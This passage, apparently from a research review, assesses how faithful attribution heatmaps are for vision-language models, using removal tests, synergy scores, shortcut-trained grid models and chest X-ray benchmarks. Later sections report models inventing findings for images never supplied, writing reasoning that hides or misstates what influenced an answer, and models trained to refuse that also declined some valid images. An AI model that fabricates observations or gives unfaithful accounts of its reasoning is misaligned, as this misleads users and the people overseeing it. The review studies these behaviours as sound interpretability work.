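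Reversing the map's ranking of patches would swap the insertion and deletion scores, because blurring the least important patches first produces the same pictures as restoring the most important ones first, in the opposite order. Insertion minus deletion, 0.58 here, is a useful summary of the two scores. It is about zero for a random ranking and negative for a map that does worse than random.

Some versions of the test break this symmetry. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) replace each value on the deletion curve with the lowest value so far, and each value on the insertion curve with the highest so far. This improves both scores for any map whose curves go both up and down, so even a random order would score higher on insertion than on deletion. They compare eight methods but not a random order, so it is hard to say how far above chance the weaker methods are.

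Both tests also use only the order of a map's scores, not their size. Magnitude aligned scoring (MAS), which Yuan and colleagues also report, adds a penalty when the share of the map's relevance removed differs from the model's loss of confidence. In the example, blurring the top fifth lowers the rescaled confidence to 0.4. If those patches held 60% of the map's total relevance, 40% remains, which matches the confidence, so there is no penalty. A nearly flat map with the same order would still have about 80% left, so MAS would add about 0.4 to the deletion curve at that point.

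### Methods that optimise their own score

On MMVP with LLaVA-1.5, the mask search of Xing and colleagues scored 0.366 for deletion and 0.811 for insertion, while Grad-CAM scored 0.679 and 0.441. Grad-CAM's deletion score is higher than its insertion score, so its map did worse than a random order. Reversing the map's ranking should give about 0.441 for deletion and 0.679 for insertion. T-MM, a method for transformers, also did worse than random, scoring 0.778 and 0.418. Beating these two methods is therefore not much of an achievement. IIA, a method based on integrated gradients, was a far stronger baseline, scoring 0.401 and 0.805.

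The search also has an advantage because it optimises nearly the same two scores used in the test, with the same blurred baseline. IIA optimises neither score, yet it came within 0.035 and 0.006 of the search on LLaVA-1.5. On LLaVA-OneVision, which reads images at several resolutions, the gaps were 0.271 and 0.227. The scores alone can't show how much of the search's lead comes from finding better evidence and how much from optimising for the test.

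In *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) see the overlap as a strength, because a search "directly optimizes quantities aligned with faithfulness". They have a point, since if blurring a small region destroys the answer, that is a fact about the model, however the program found the region. But a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a better account of what the model used. In one of their examples, the insertion score for the same hallucinated "yes" rose from 0.772 to 0.889 when a different search chose the first regions. The model hadn't changed, but the second ordering produced partial pictures that kept it more confident in that answer.

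Scoring the finished masks with another kind of removal, such as painting plausible background over the evidence, could reduce the circularity. A mask that scored well because of an artifact of blurring would then lose that advantage.

Circularity can also be partial, in which case its effect can be measured. Yuan and colleagues introduce VTRACE, which follows contributions from the input through the words of the model's reasoning. Its last step rescales the image scores by how much the response's likelihood falls when the image or the text is masked, which is close to what their joint test of image and text measures. Removing the rescaling worsened the joint deletion score only from 0.187 to 0.200, and the insertion score from 0.610 to 0.602. Removing the tracing through reasoning words worsened them to 0.273 and 0.470, so most of VTRACE's performance does not come from the rescaling.

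The choice of questions matters too. Xing and colleagues kept only those where blurring clearly changed the answer's probability for every model they tested. This left 35% of MMVP, 47% of MMStar and 34% of CV-Bench. Some filter is necessary because rescaling divides by that change. If the original and blurred pictures gave probabilities of 0.90 and 0.88, a shift of 0.01 would move the rescaled curve by 0.5. But the published scores exclude more than half of the questions, including those where a convincing heatmap would be most misleading.

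### Unnatural inputs

Few images in a model's training data look like a photograph with scattered blurry patches. If the probability of "yes" falls, the cause may be the missing racket or the strangeness of the picture. Black patches are probably worse because they add sharp edges and a new colour. Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, chose a strong blur over black for this reason, but they replaced words with padding tokens, which do not normally appear in the middle of a question.

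To limit the damage, Liang and colleagues emphasise the scores for the first 10%, 20% and 30% of the picture, though they also plot the full curves. *Saliency-R1* (2026) reports scores at 5%, 15% and 30%. Focusing on small shares helps with deletion, because most of the picture is still intact. It makes the problem worse for insertion, where restoring 10% of the pixels leaves 90% missing.

Researchers who study text models have tried a softer form of removal that keeps each word at random, with a probability equal to its attribution score, instead of deleting the top words. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that a method whose scores are high on average keeps more of the text. It can therefore look more faithful just because the model receives more text.

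Their remedy is to raise every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share $\pi$ of the $m$ words:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Scores of 0.64 and 0.16 for two words would keep 40% of the text on average. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the scores become 0.8 and 0.4, which would keep 60%.

Huang and Chan also run a version that keeps the attention weights from the intact input, so removing a word takes away its content but cannot redirect attention to other words. The same distinction would be useful for images, since blurring a patch may change the answer by redirecting attention. A simpler check is to blur a region of the same size and shape away from the evidence. If confidence falls just as far, damage to the picture is a likely cause.

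### Scoring free text

An image classifier has a fixed list of classes, so a test can track the probability of one class as the picture changes. A multimodal model, however, may write a different sentence each time. In the supplement to their paper on TAM, Li and colleagues argue that this makes removal tests invalid for such models, because words vanish or their context shifts, leaving no fixed output whose confidence can be compared. They add that the repeated runs would require an unacceptable amount of computation. They therefore evaluated TAM only on plausibility.

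The reply is that the model doesn't have to write anything during the test. The program can supply the original answer as text and ask only how probable each word is, given the altered picture and the words before it. Liang and colleagues do this for object words in captions, using

$$s_t(I) = \log P(T_t \mid T_{<t}, I)$$

where $T_t$ is the word under test. The cost is modest as well, because one run gives the probabilities of all the words in a fixed answer. Yuan and colleagues change the input in at most 20 steps, so each curve takes no more than 21 runs, however long the answer is.

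TAM does rather well on the removal test, even though its creators rejected that test. When Liang and colleagues removed the highest-scoring 30% of the picture, the log-probability of the object word in Qwen2-VL-2B's captions fell by 1.96 with a plain decoding map (equivalent to Grad-CAM here), 2.18 with TAM and 2.40 with their own ERCR. The word's probability therefore typically fell to about a seventh, a ninth and an eleventh of its original value. On InternVL2.5-8B, the log-probability fell by only 0.48 with the plain map and by 2.02 with TAM.

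Holding the text fixed lets the model predict some later words from earlier ones, such as "racket" from "tennis". A flat curve then means that the picture added little to what the sentence already said. The model may still have needed the picture to start that sentence.

In a long answer, a large change in the probability of the most important token can also have little effect on the score. Yuan and colleagues score a whole chain of reasoning by the geometric mean of its token probabilities. If blurring two dogs lowers the probability of the final "two" from 0.9 to 0.01 and leaves the other 199 token probabilities unchanged, the mean falls by only about 2%. Rescaling doesn't fully solve this, because blurring the rest of the picture also makes descriptive words less likely, and there are many more of them than answer tokens. To explain why the model said "two", it would be better to score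 that token separately.

Within those limits, relevance propagation performs reasonably well. Of the seven existing methods that Yuan and colleagues tested on MMStar with Qwen3-VL-8B, AttnLRP had the best image-only scores, 0.384 for deletion and 0.563 for insertion. VTRACE scored 0.352 and 0.600. Across the benchmarks, VTRACE's image-only deletion score was somewhat worse for wrong answers (0.398) than for correct ones (0.333), while its insertion score was almost the same.

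### When the text is enough

Blurring the racket may leave the answer unchanged because the model can reach "yes" another way. Ky and colleagues consider an extreme case, a model that stays fully confident as long as it has either the image or the text. The probability stays at 1 whichever patches the program blurs. Every map then gets an unrescaled deletion score of 1, the worst possible, and an insertion score of 1, the best possible, so neither score can be used to tell a perfect map from a random one.

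They illustrate this with the question "Is there a tennis racket?". When they used the human-drawn box as the map, the deletion curve hardly moved, and they blame the test.

But the box marks the racket, which may not be what the model used. If the model output "yes" based on the wording alone, a flat curve is the right result, and a map that highlights the racket is plausible but unfaithful. The paradox is real only if the model does use the racket but would produce the same answer from the text without it. Removing one input at a time cannot distinguish these cases.

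Ky and colleagues then ranked nine methods, including a random order, once by removing patches and once by removing words. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of $\tau = -0.06$. Of the 36 pairs of methods, 17 came out in the same order in both rankings and 19 in the opposite order, about what chance would give.

They attribute the disagreement to redundancy between image and text, but other explanations are possible. A method that ranks patches well won't necessarily rank words well. Some of the scores also look wrong. On RePOPE, a relabelled version of POPE, random word orders for LLaVA-1.5 had an average insertion-minus-deletion score of −0.633, although by symmetry it should be near zero. RePOPE's questions have almost identical wording, so restarting the random number generator for each question could have produced the same order every time. That is a guess, but something other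 than redundancy must be involved.

For Qwen2.5-VL, every method's image scores were between −0.005 and 0.008 on all three benchmarks, no better than a random order. Redundancy could explain this on RePOPE, but it is a less plausible explanation on MMStar, where people selected questions that most models fail without the image.

### A score for joint use

To get around redundancy, Ky and colleagues measure how much the image and text achieve together beyond what each achieves alone. Write $f(I,T)$ for the model's confidence with both inputs, and $\emptyset$ for an input that the program has masked. The joint gain over having neither input is $f(I,T) - f(\emptyset,\emptyset)$. Subtracting the gain from the image alone and the gain from the text alone leaves the synergy:

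$$f(I,T) - f(I,\emptyset) - f(\emptyset,T) + f(\emptyset,\emptyset)$$

If the model needs both inputs, this is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. If either is enough, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

To score a map, the program applies the formula to the highlighted parts. With $I_k$ and $T_k$ for the top share $k$ of the patches and words, the insertion version is

$$s_{\text{ins}}(k) = f(I_k,T_k) - f(I_k,\emptyset) - f(\emptyset,T_k) + f(\emptyset,\emptyset)$$

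The deletion version starts from the full input and removes the same parts:

$$s_{\text{del}}(k) = f(I \setminus I_k,\, T \setminus T_k) - f(I \setminus I_k,\, T) - f(I,\, T \setminus T_k) + f(I,T)$$

The final score is the average of the areas under the two curves.

When all the evidence for an answer is in one patch and one word, a perfect map ranks both first, so its score is +1 if the model needs both and −1 if either is enough. A random map places both in the top share $k$ with probability $k^2$, and the area under $k^2$ is one third.

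| What the model needs | Perfect map | Random map | Evidence ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both patch and word | +1 | +1/3 | 0 |
| Either one | −1 | −1/3 | 0 |
| Only the patch | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score works as intended in the first row. In the second, the redundant case it was supposed to fix, it ranks the maps in reverse order, with the worst map first. In the third, a correct map of a model that uses only the image gets no credit. The score therefore measures whether a map finds jointly necessary evidence, which is narrower than faithfulness.

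Ky and colleagues checked the score against the Shapley interaction index, a measure from game theory that averages the same kind of synergy over many combinations of the remaining inputs. On 200 examples the rank correlation was 0.92, and the score took 11 seconds per example, compared with 281 for the index. This shows that the score approximates the index accurately. It doesn't address the reversed order in the table, since the full index also counts redundancy as negative.

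They then fitted a statistical model that accounts for differences between models, benchmarks and questions. The table gives each method's advantage over a random map.

| Method | Overall | RePOPE | CV-Bench | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | +0.029 | +0.028 | +0.030 | +0.032 |
| Attention rollout | +0.028 | +0.022 | +0.034 | +0.037 |
| Rollout with gradients | +0.026 | +0.013 | +0.040 | +0.041 |
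| Input times gradient | +0.017 | +0.015 | +0.023 | +0.016 |
| Integrated gradients | +0.016 | +0.017 | +0.015 | +0.013 |
| Grad-CAM | +0.011 | +0.016 | +0.005 | +0.007 |
| LLaVA-CAM | +0.008 | +0.011 | +0.005 | +0.006 |
| TAM | +0.008 | +0.002 | +0.013 | +0.017 |

LLaVA-CAM and TAM, the two methods built for vision-language models, come last. Ky and colleagues suspect that these methods behave like object detectors and highlight whatever stands out. For a question about how many scarves a picture showed, both highlighted a bright red mat. Their explanation may well be partly right, but the score also depends on how a method ranks words, so a poor score doesn't necessarily mean that the image heatmap is poor.

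All the differences are small. AttnLRP's average score was 0.102 with a standard deviation of 0.13 between items, so its advantage over a random map is less than a quarter of that spread. With thousands of questions the advantage is statistically reliable, but we can learn little from it about any single heatmap. AttnLRP's first place also depends on RePOPE, since both versions of rollout beat it on the other two benchmarks. Plain rollout produces the same map for "yes" as for "no", yet it finished within 0.001 of AttnLRP, so the score is probably not very sensitive to whether a map explains the particular answer.

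AttnLRP may have been at a disadvantage, though. Ky and colleagues had to leave out the γ-rule, which reduces noise in the image encoder, because it caused numerical failures.

It might be better to use the synergy formula to sort the questions before scoring any maps. Its four confidences take only four runs per question, and they indicate whether the model needs both inputs, needs only the image, or can answer from either one alone. Deletion and insertion on the image suit questions where confidence drops sharply without the image, and the synergy score suits questions where the model needs both inputs. Where either input is enough, neither test can identify a good map.

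## Testing maps on models whose evidence is known

Removal tests compare a map with the effects of damaging the picture, and they cannot identify a good map when the model can answer from the text alone. Researchers can instead choose or build models for which they know in advance what a correct map must show. In the oldest version of this approach, they destroy what the model has learned and check that the map changes.

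### Scrambling the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. A randomised classifier can no longer recognise a bird, so a map of its evidence should look different. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, gave almost the same map throughout. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program with no learned weights.

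Integrated gradients and gradient times input were harder to judge. Both methods multiply by the input, so the bird's outline stayed visible after many layers were scrambled. But the signs of the scores changed so much that the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately. The correlation stayed high only when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs. AttnLRP is a modified form of gradient times input, so anyone testing it this way should keep the signs.

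The result can still depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) scrambled a transformer for medical images and found that one method's old and new maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which suggests a clear failure, but the brightest tenth of the patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give. Cosine similarity is high for any two fairly flat maps. If two maps each give 10 of 100 patches a score of 1.2 and the rest 1, their cosine similarity is 0.996 even when none of the bright patches overlap. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two revised tests, one that averages over samples to reduce noise and one that avoids similarity measures.

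Passing the scrambling test proves little. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls such checks necessary but not sufficient. For example, a program that used the model's weights to seed a random number generator would pass, because it would draw a completely different map once the weights were scrambled, but neither map would mean anything. A stronger test needs a model whose evidence is known.

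### Two models and one question

*GridVQA-X* (Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues, 2026) trained two such models. The pictures are grids of coloured shapes, and most of the questions concern positions, such as "How many blue pentagons are left of the red circle?" Here the blue pentagons to the left of the circle are the targets, the circle is the anchor, and everything else is a distractor. Questions can have up to three anchors, and some ask only whether a target exists.

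Both models use MDETR, an architecture that detects the objects mentioned in a text, but they are trained on different pictures. The "pure" grids include look-alikes, which match the target's description but are in the wrong place, so a model has to check positions. The "spurious" grids have no look-alikes, so a model trained on them can ignore the circle and always get the right answer by counting every blue pentagon.

 

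Suppose a pure grid has a red circle, a green square, and five blue pentagons, three to the left of the circle and two to the right. The spatial model, trained on pure grids, should answer 3, and the counting model, trained on spurious ones, should answer 5. The table shows what a correct map would mark under Belsare and colleagues' rules.

| Object | Spatial model | Counting model |
|---|---|---|
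| Red circle | Marked | Unmarked |
| Three pentagons on the left | Marked | Marked |
| Two pentagons on the right | Unmarked | Marked |
| Green square | Unmarked | Unmarked |

Judging by its accuracy, the counting model learned the shortcut. It scored 100% on spurious grids but 49% on pure ones. On sparse pure grids, when counting questions named both colour and shape, it correctly answered only 8% of those with two anchors and 14% of those with three. It still scored 100% on questions without a spatial relation, such as "Is there any red circle?"

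The rule for the spatial model is less certain. Belsare and colleagues argue that any relevance on a distractor is an error, because changing a distractor cannot change the correct answer. But turning a green square on the left into a blue pentagon would change the answer to 4. The proof also doesn't cover how a model reaches the correct answer. The model has to check the two pentagons on the right before leaving them out, so a faithful map might give them some relevance.

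### How the maps scored

Belsare and colleagues tested three mapping methods. DIME separates the contributions of image and text from their interaction, the tested version of MultiViz uses gradients, and MultiSHAP uses the Shapley interaction index. The table gives averages for sparse grids, with each model tested on its own kind of grid. Localisation here is measured with absolute relevance scores.

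| Method | Localisation, spatial model | Localisation, counting model | IoU, spatial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIME | 25% | 23% | 21% |
| MultiViz | 44% | 44% | 5% |
| MultiSHAP | 62% | 69% | 54% |

They conclude that the methods fail to tell the two models apart, and that MultiSHAP even scores higher for the shortcut model. However, perfect maps would also get equal scores in this comparison. Removing the two pentagons on the right turns the example into a spurious grid. A perfect map of the counting model then puts all its relevance on the three remaining pentagons, which are the targets, and scores 100%. A perfect map of the spatial model also scores 100% on a pure grid. MultiSHAP's score could be higher for the counting model because spurious grids have no look-alikes to wrongly receive relevance.

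Two other comparisons would separate the models. On a pure grid, if a perfect map divided relevance equally among the marked objects, the counting model's localisation would fall to 60%, because two of its five pentagons are look-alikes. On a spurious grid, such a map would give the circle a quarter of the spatial model's relevance and none of the counting model's. Belsare and colleagues also ran the counting model on pure grids, but the averages behind their main claim match the results on each model's own grids.

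The evidence against the individual methods is better. MultiViz's maps hardly match the objects, with an IoU of 5%. DIME spreads relevance so widely that its localisation score rises when the grid gets more crowded, while its IoU does not. MultiSHAP finds objects well but also highlights the look-alikes when it explains the spatial model. That may be partly legitimate, because Shapley methods average over versions of the input with other parts hidden. If the circle is hidden, the spatial model may count the pentagons on the right too.

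Belsare and colleagues also tested methods that produce a single number for how much a model combines image and text. One of them, EMAP, replaces the model with the closest sum of an image-only function and a text-only function, and measures how much predictive power is lost. It attributed about 60% of the counting model's predictive power to interaction. They call this a hallucination, but counting a named shape requires both inputs. Suppose one picture has three pentagons and one square, another has one pentagon and three squares, and the model is asked "How many pentagons?" and "How many squares?" about each. The best sum of separate functions predicts 2 every time, so all the variation in the answers comes from interaction, even though the task needs no spatial reasoning.

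### Removing a finding from an X-ray

Real pictures don't come with a known rule, but researchers can edit them. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, used chest X-rays in which experts had drawn boxes around abnormal findings. They asked six multimodal models questions of the form "Is there evidence of [finding] in the image?" and kept a question only if it passed three checks:

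1. The model answered correctly.
2. The answer changed when RadEdit, an image-editing model, removed the finding inside the box.
3. The answer stayed the same when RadEdit edited the area outside the box.

For those questions, the model's answer depends on what is inside the box, so the box represents more than the experts' opinion. It may not contain all the evidence, though. The checks also exclude wrong answers and tend to exclude findings that depend on the whole image, such as the width of the heart relative to the chest.

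Only 1.4% to 20.3% of the questions passed all three checks, depending on the model, the dataset and whether the model reasoned before answering. When Gemma3-4B answered without reasoning first, it got 85% of the ImaGenome questions right, but only 3% passed all three checks. Every question was about a finding that was present, so a tendency to say "yes" would produce this pattern. RadEdit may also have failed to remove the finding convincingly in some cases.

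Xiong and colleagues then tested 11 existing methods and their own, MedFocus. The table shows the average IoU for some of these methods when the models answered directly.

| Method | ImaGenome | VinDR-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 5.7% | 1.9% | 4.1% |
| Attention from one selected head | 15.9% | 6.9% | 14.3% |
| Occlusion | 22.2% | 13.6% | 20.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5% | 8.5% | 20.3% |
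| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2% | 7.7% | 22.7% |
| MedFocus | 54.3% | 14.9% | 33.0% |

Gradient-weighted attention has the best score of the existing methods on two datasets, but its boxes contained the entire annotated region practically every time. The boxes almost certainly covered nearly the whole picture, so the method outscored the others without narrowing down where the evidence was.

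Part of the problem comes from converting maps to boxes. Xiong and colleagues kept roughly the top tenth of the scores and drew a box around each connected group of pixels, so a thin diagonal streak could produce a box as large as the picture. Choosing a better threshold for each method and model raised integrated gradients from 13.2% to 26.4% on average, and occlusion from 20.4% to 25.8%. But gradient-weighted attention averages about 26% when weighted by the number of questions, so the tuned methods only matched it.

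The very low score for LRP may not apply to AttnLRP. Xiong and colleagues describe their version of LRP as propagating attention-based relevance, and they cite the original 2015 method.

### How MedFocus finds a region

MedFocus chooses among 11 anatomical regions, such as the left lung or the outline of the heart, and four pairs, such as both lungs, rather than scoring individual pixels. To find the regions, it starts from a normal X-ray whose regions are already marked and calculates how to move its brightness, pixel by pixel, to match the new picture with the least total movement. Each region's pixels move along with the brightness. The calculation allows some brightness to appear or disappear, since disease can change how much tissue shows up. MedSAM, a model that outlines structures in medical images, then refines the regions.

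MedFocus next blacks out a box around each region $c$ and measures how much less likely the original answer becomes:

$$\Delta_c = \sum_t \max\big(0,\; \log p(y_t \mid x, q, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid \tilde{x}_c, q, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $x$ is the X-ray, $\tilde{x}_c$ is the copy with the region blacked out, $q$ is the question and $y_t$ is a token of the original answer. The region with the largest drop becomes the explanation. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.90, which falls to 0.60 when the heart is blacked out and to 0.85 when the left lung is. The drops in log probability are 0.41 and 0.06, so MedFocus selects the heart. If blacking out a region never lowers the answer's probability below 75% of its original value, MedFocus returns the whole picture.

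Blacking out the selected region lowered the average probability of the original answer to 0.22, while blacking out a box of the same size elsewhere lowered it only to 0.57. This is good evidence that the region matters, although some of the gap is inevitable because MedFocus picks the region with the largest effect.

MedFocus's lead in the table is harder to interpret. Its 11 candidate regions come from ImaGenome, the dataset where its lead is largest, so they have much the same shapes as the expected answers. Of the 804 ImaGenome questions, 767 have an annotation that covers a lung, and MedFocus included each lung in about three quarters of its explanations. A program that always boxed both lungs might do well and would be a useful baseline. On VinDR-CXR, where the annotated regions are much smaller, MedFocus is barely ahead of occlusion and often returns a whole lung when the finding is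 a small nodule.

A separate audit suggests that existing maps are also weak outside this benchmark. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) compared the heatmaps of medical vision-language models with control boxes and with radiologists' outlines, and hid patches to see which affected the output. Every vision-language model failed at least one of these three tests, while classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed them all.

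### From small models to large ones

The grid results don't transfer directly to models such as LLaVA-1.5. Belsare and colleagues acknowledge that their flat grids lack the noise of real pictures and test only simple attributes, comparisons and spatial relations. The methods tested also differ. Ky and colleagues left MultiSHAP out of their comparison on larger models because the number of combinations it must consider doubles with each added token, and the grid experiments did not include AttnLRP or TAM.

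Giving the grids to a large model would not solve this, because we would no longer know what evidence the model used. Qwen3-VL-30B counted a named shape correctly in 70% of sparse grids, but in only 20% when the shape also had to be in a given direction from one anchor. LLaVA-1.5 scored 16% and 22% on the same two tasks. Such a model may be guessing, counting everything or reasoning badly about positions, and a correct map would look different in each case.

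A better intermediate test would be to fine-tune two copies of LLaVA-1.5, one on pure grids and one on spurious grids, and confirm their behaviour before making attribution maps. A method that could not tell the copies apart on pure grids would be hard to trust on photographs. Passing this test would be weaker evidence than failing it, because photographs offer many more shortcuts than grids do.

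### Training a model towards a region

It may seem simpler to train a model to use the right region in the first place. The grid models are a warning against assuming that this works. Before learning to answer questions, both went through a training phase that rewarded them for drawing boxes around the objects mentioned in the text. The counting model still learned to answer without checking positions. (The main text says that the two models had identical losses, but the supplement mentions adjusting the box loss to make them differ, so the comparison may not be perfectly clean.)

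Another risk of rewarding the map itself, as *Saliency-R1* does, is that training can change the map without changing what the answer depends on. Suppose two patches on the racket contribute +5 and −5 to the logit for "yes", and the rest of the picture contributes +2. Measured by absolute values, the racket holds 10/12 of the relevance, or 83%. But if the contributions simply add up, removing both patches leaves the logit unchanged. A reward for localisation would be higher for this model than for one in which the racket contributes +3 and the rest +2, although only the second model's answer depends on the racket.

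The X-ray checks can measure whether training has changed what a model relies on, because they use edited pictures instead of maps. Xiong and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between Gemma3-4B and its medically trained counterpart, MedGemma-4B. With direct answers, the share of ImaGenome questions that passed all three checks was 3.0% for Gemma and 19.9% for MedGemma. On PadChest-GR, the shares were 2.8% for Gemma and 7.2% for MedGemma. On VinDR-CXR, MedGemma's share was slightly lower, at 4.4% against 5.1%, so medical training did not always come with more frequent reliance on the marked region.

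## What a well-placed map shows about the model's reasoning

Suppose LLaVA-1.5 answers "Yes, there is a racket in the corner" and the map highlights that corner. A reader might conclude that the model had information about the racket there, that the "yes" depended on it, that the model recognised the object as a racket, and that it reached the answer in the way its sentence suggests. Each claim is stronger than the last and needs its own evidence.

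### Information at a place

Researchers often use a probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from a model's internal vectors, to test what a token contains. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained probes on the image tokens covering each object to predict whether the prompt was asking about that object. When the task came before the image, accuracy was at chance in the early layers and peaked in the middle to late layers. When the prompt was empty, or described all the objects without asking anything, accuracy stayed at chance in every layer.

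The tokens covering a racket can hold different information under different prompts, at least in models that process the prompt before the image. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, and the model may never use it.

### Whether the answer depended on it

Removal tests address dependence, but they damage the picture. A stronger test leaves the picture intact, changes which part the model attends to, and predicts the new answer. Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, did this with six-panel comic strips and Qwen3-VL-8B. They asked about each panel in turn and scored every attention head by how much of its attention went to the panel in question:

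$$\text{GazeScore} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} A_{kk}$$

Here $A_{kk}$ is the attention on panel $k$ when the prompt asks about panel $k$. The 100 highest-scoring heads, 8.7% of the total, were forced to put all their image attention on one panel, and the model was then asked for the main event in the strip. Its answer described the chosen panel in 83.1% of cases, compared with 16.7% by chance. The same change to other heads had no such effect, and changing every head produced nonsense.

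The effect also appeared in photographs. When Gandikota and Bau steered the heads to an object's box, the model named that object 76.5% of the time, compared with 25.9% when they steered other heads. This test is more specific than the control experiment for LIME, which changed the loss target but measured only accuracy.

Steering shows that these heads can determine an answer, but not that the model needs them for an ordinary answer. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) examined this in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, using strips in which every panel held a shape and a letter. A typical question was "What is the letter inside the star?" They copied in internal values from a run with a different picture and question, and chose the two runs so that each kind of copied information would lead to a different letter.

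This time they selected 32 heads by their effect on the answer. When they blocked those heads' attention to the image, the model still gave the correct letter in 88.2% of cases, because text tokens between "star" and the answer also carried the letter from the image. When they blocked both routes, accuracy fell to 2.6%. An attention map drawn from the answer's position would miss the route through the text tokens, and a test that blocked only the direct route would make the panel seem almost irrelevant.

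Heads that attend to a region also differ in how much they contribute to the answer. When the 32 heads read the content of another picture, the answer changed to that picture's letter in 93.7% of cases. The figure was 50.0% for the 100 heads chosen by attention in the earlier study. Some of that gap may come from the difference in tasks, since describing a comic takes more than reading letters.

A map of these heads also doesn't explain why the model chose the panel. A separate set of 16 heads, acting at the word "star", matches the word to the image, and the 32 heads only read from the matched panel. The heatmap would look the same if a model had instead learned that the star is always in the third panel.

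These results may not hold for LLaVA-1.5, which many attribution studies use. Gandikota and Bau conclude that the LLaVA family has no comparable set of heads, and suspect this is because its image encoder stayed frozen during training. But redirection still reached 39.0% in the larger LLaVA-1.5, against 13.8% for other heads, so such heads seem to be weaker there rather than absent.

### The right region and the wrong answer

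A model can use the right part of a picture and still misread it. Xing and colleagues drew 100 questions at random and judged whether each answer was correct and whether the map highlighted a region that a person would find sensible. On spatial and reasoning questions, models often attended to the right region but answered wrongly. LLaVA-OneVision's maps highlighted more sensible regions than LLaVA-1.5's on most kinds of question, but its answers were not always better. Cambrian, which combines several image encoders, did well at counting, though its maps often highlighted regions that made little sense to a person.

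The study covered five kinds of question, so if they were evenly spread it had only about 20 of each, and the judgement about regions was subjective. It also can't show whether a model used odd evidence or the map marked the wrong place. Still, some maps suggested the cause of an error. When LLaVA-OneVision wrongly called a flower yellow, its map highlighted the pistil instead of the petals.

*MLLMs Know Where to Look*, which found equally strong attention to the correct box for right and wrong answers, also investigated what caused the wrong ones. It grouped questions about text in photographs by the size of the box. LLaVA-1.5 answered 39.4% correctly when the box covered less than 0.5% of the picture (under three of the model's 576 patches) and 50.7% when it covered at least 5%. Adding an enlarged crop of the box raised these figures to 70.0% and 57.0%. Locating small text was therefore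 probably not the model's main problem.

But the crop both adds detail and points to the right place, and pointing alone may account for some of the gain. Wu, Yu and Latecki raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy just by copying the correct region's tokens, which added no detail.

Audio models show a similar mismatch when their attention heads locate a sound but the models give the wrong timestamps for it. Even when a map marks the correct region and the answer is correct, the model's reasoning may be wrong. The counting model in *GridVQA-X*, for example, answered every question about its own grids without checking any positions.

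### Descriptions of images that nobody supplied

The experiments by Asadi and colleagues are a strong reason not to treat a model's detailed, accurate-sounding description as confirmation of the map. The closed models they tested often described images that nobody had supplied. With extra instructions of the kind that benchmarks commonly use, most of the models did so 90–100% of the time.

Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose medical images without giving it the images. They did this 200 times for each of five kinds of image, such as chest X-rays and skin photographs. The model made up findings, and reported disease more often than normal results. Melanoma and heart attacks were among its common diagnoses.

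GPT-5.1's scores also depended on whether it was told that the image was missing. When Asadi and colleagues told it so and asked it to guess, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects on one benchmark and better in five. They infer that the model has two modes of operation. A simpler possibility is that it reasons less carefully when asked to guess. Either way, a test of what a model can do without the image should leave the rest of the prompt unchanged.

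One proposed way to clean benchmarks is to delete every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. On a microscopy benchmark, this removed 77% of the questions. Since those questions have up to five options, three models guessing at random would remove about half of them, so the 77% overstates how many can be answered from the text alone.

Asadi and colleagues show only that a fluent description of an image isn't enough to conclude that the model used the image. They do not claim that models never use images, and they acknowledge that they haven't identified the mechanism. A model that describes an X-ray when none is attached may still read a real one accurately.

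Replacing the image with a wrong one of the same kind is a harder test than removing it. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) trained ten models to refuse when the image could not support an answer. The share of unsupported answers fell from 45–88% to 3–18%, but the models also refused to answer from some valid images. They stopped answering from blank images, and the remaining failures were on wrong images of the same kind. The same swap could test a map. If the answer and the highlighted lung stay the same with another patient's X-ray, the map has probably marked a place where findings usually occur.

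### Influences that the text leaves out

Written reasoning can also omit something that affected the answer. Tartaglini, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Heart Means Recursion*, gave closed models a simple coding problem that a programmer can solve either with a loop or with recursion, where a function calls itself. They added a picture of a coloured shape and told the model to look at it. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 always wrote a loop when there was no picture, but always used recursion when shown a red heart. Neither descriptions of the shapes in words nor pictures of random noise had much effect.

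The models' reasoning did not reliably reveal this influence. Gemini 3.1 Pro used recursion 40% of the time without a picture. When a shape changed that share by at least ten percentage points, 71.5% of the reasoning texts dismissed the shape as irrelevant. But if each estimate came from 20 samples, as in the main experiment, about half of all ineffective shapes would pass that threshold by chance, so some of those dismissals were probably correct.

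The evidence from GPT-5.4 is harder to dismiss. When Tartaglini and colleagues inserted the shapes without comment, the model never mentioned them in its reasoning, although some shapes raised its use of recursion by up to 50 points. Conversely, when they told the model to look at the shape and the shape had no measurable effect, 74.7% of its reasoning texts still gave the shape as the reason for its choice.

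A faithful map could reveal such a conflict by giving high relevance to the heart even though it was dismissed in the text. In this study, comparing runs with and without the picture also revealed the conflict, because the picture contained only the heart.

### Following evidence through written reasoning

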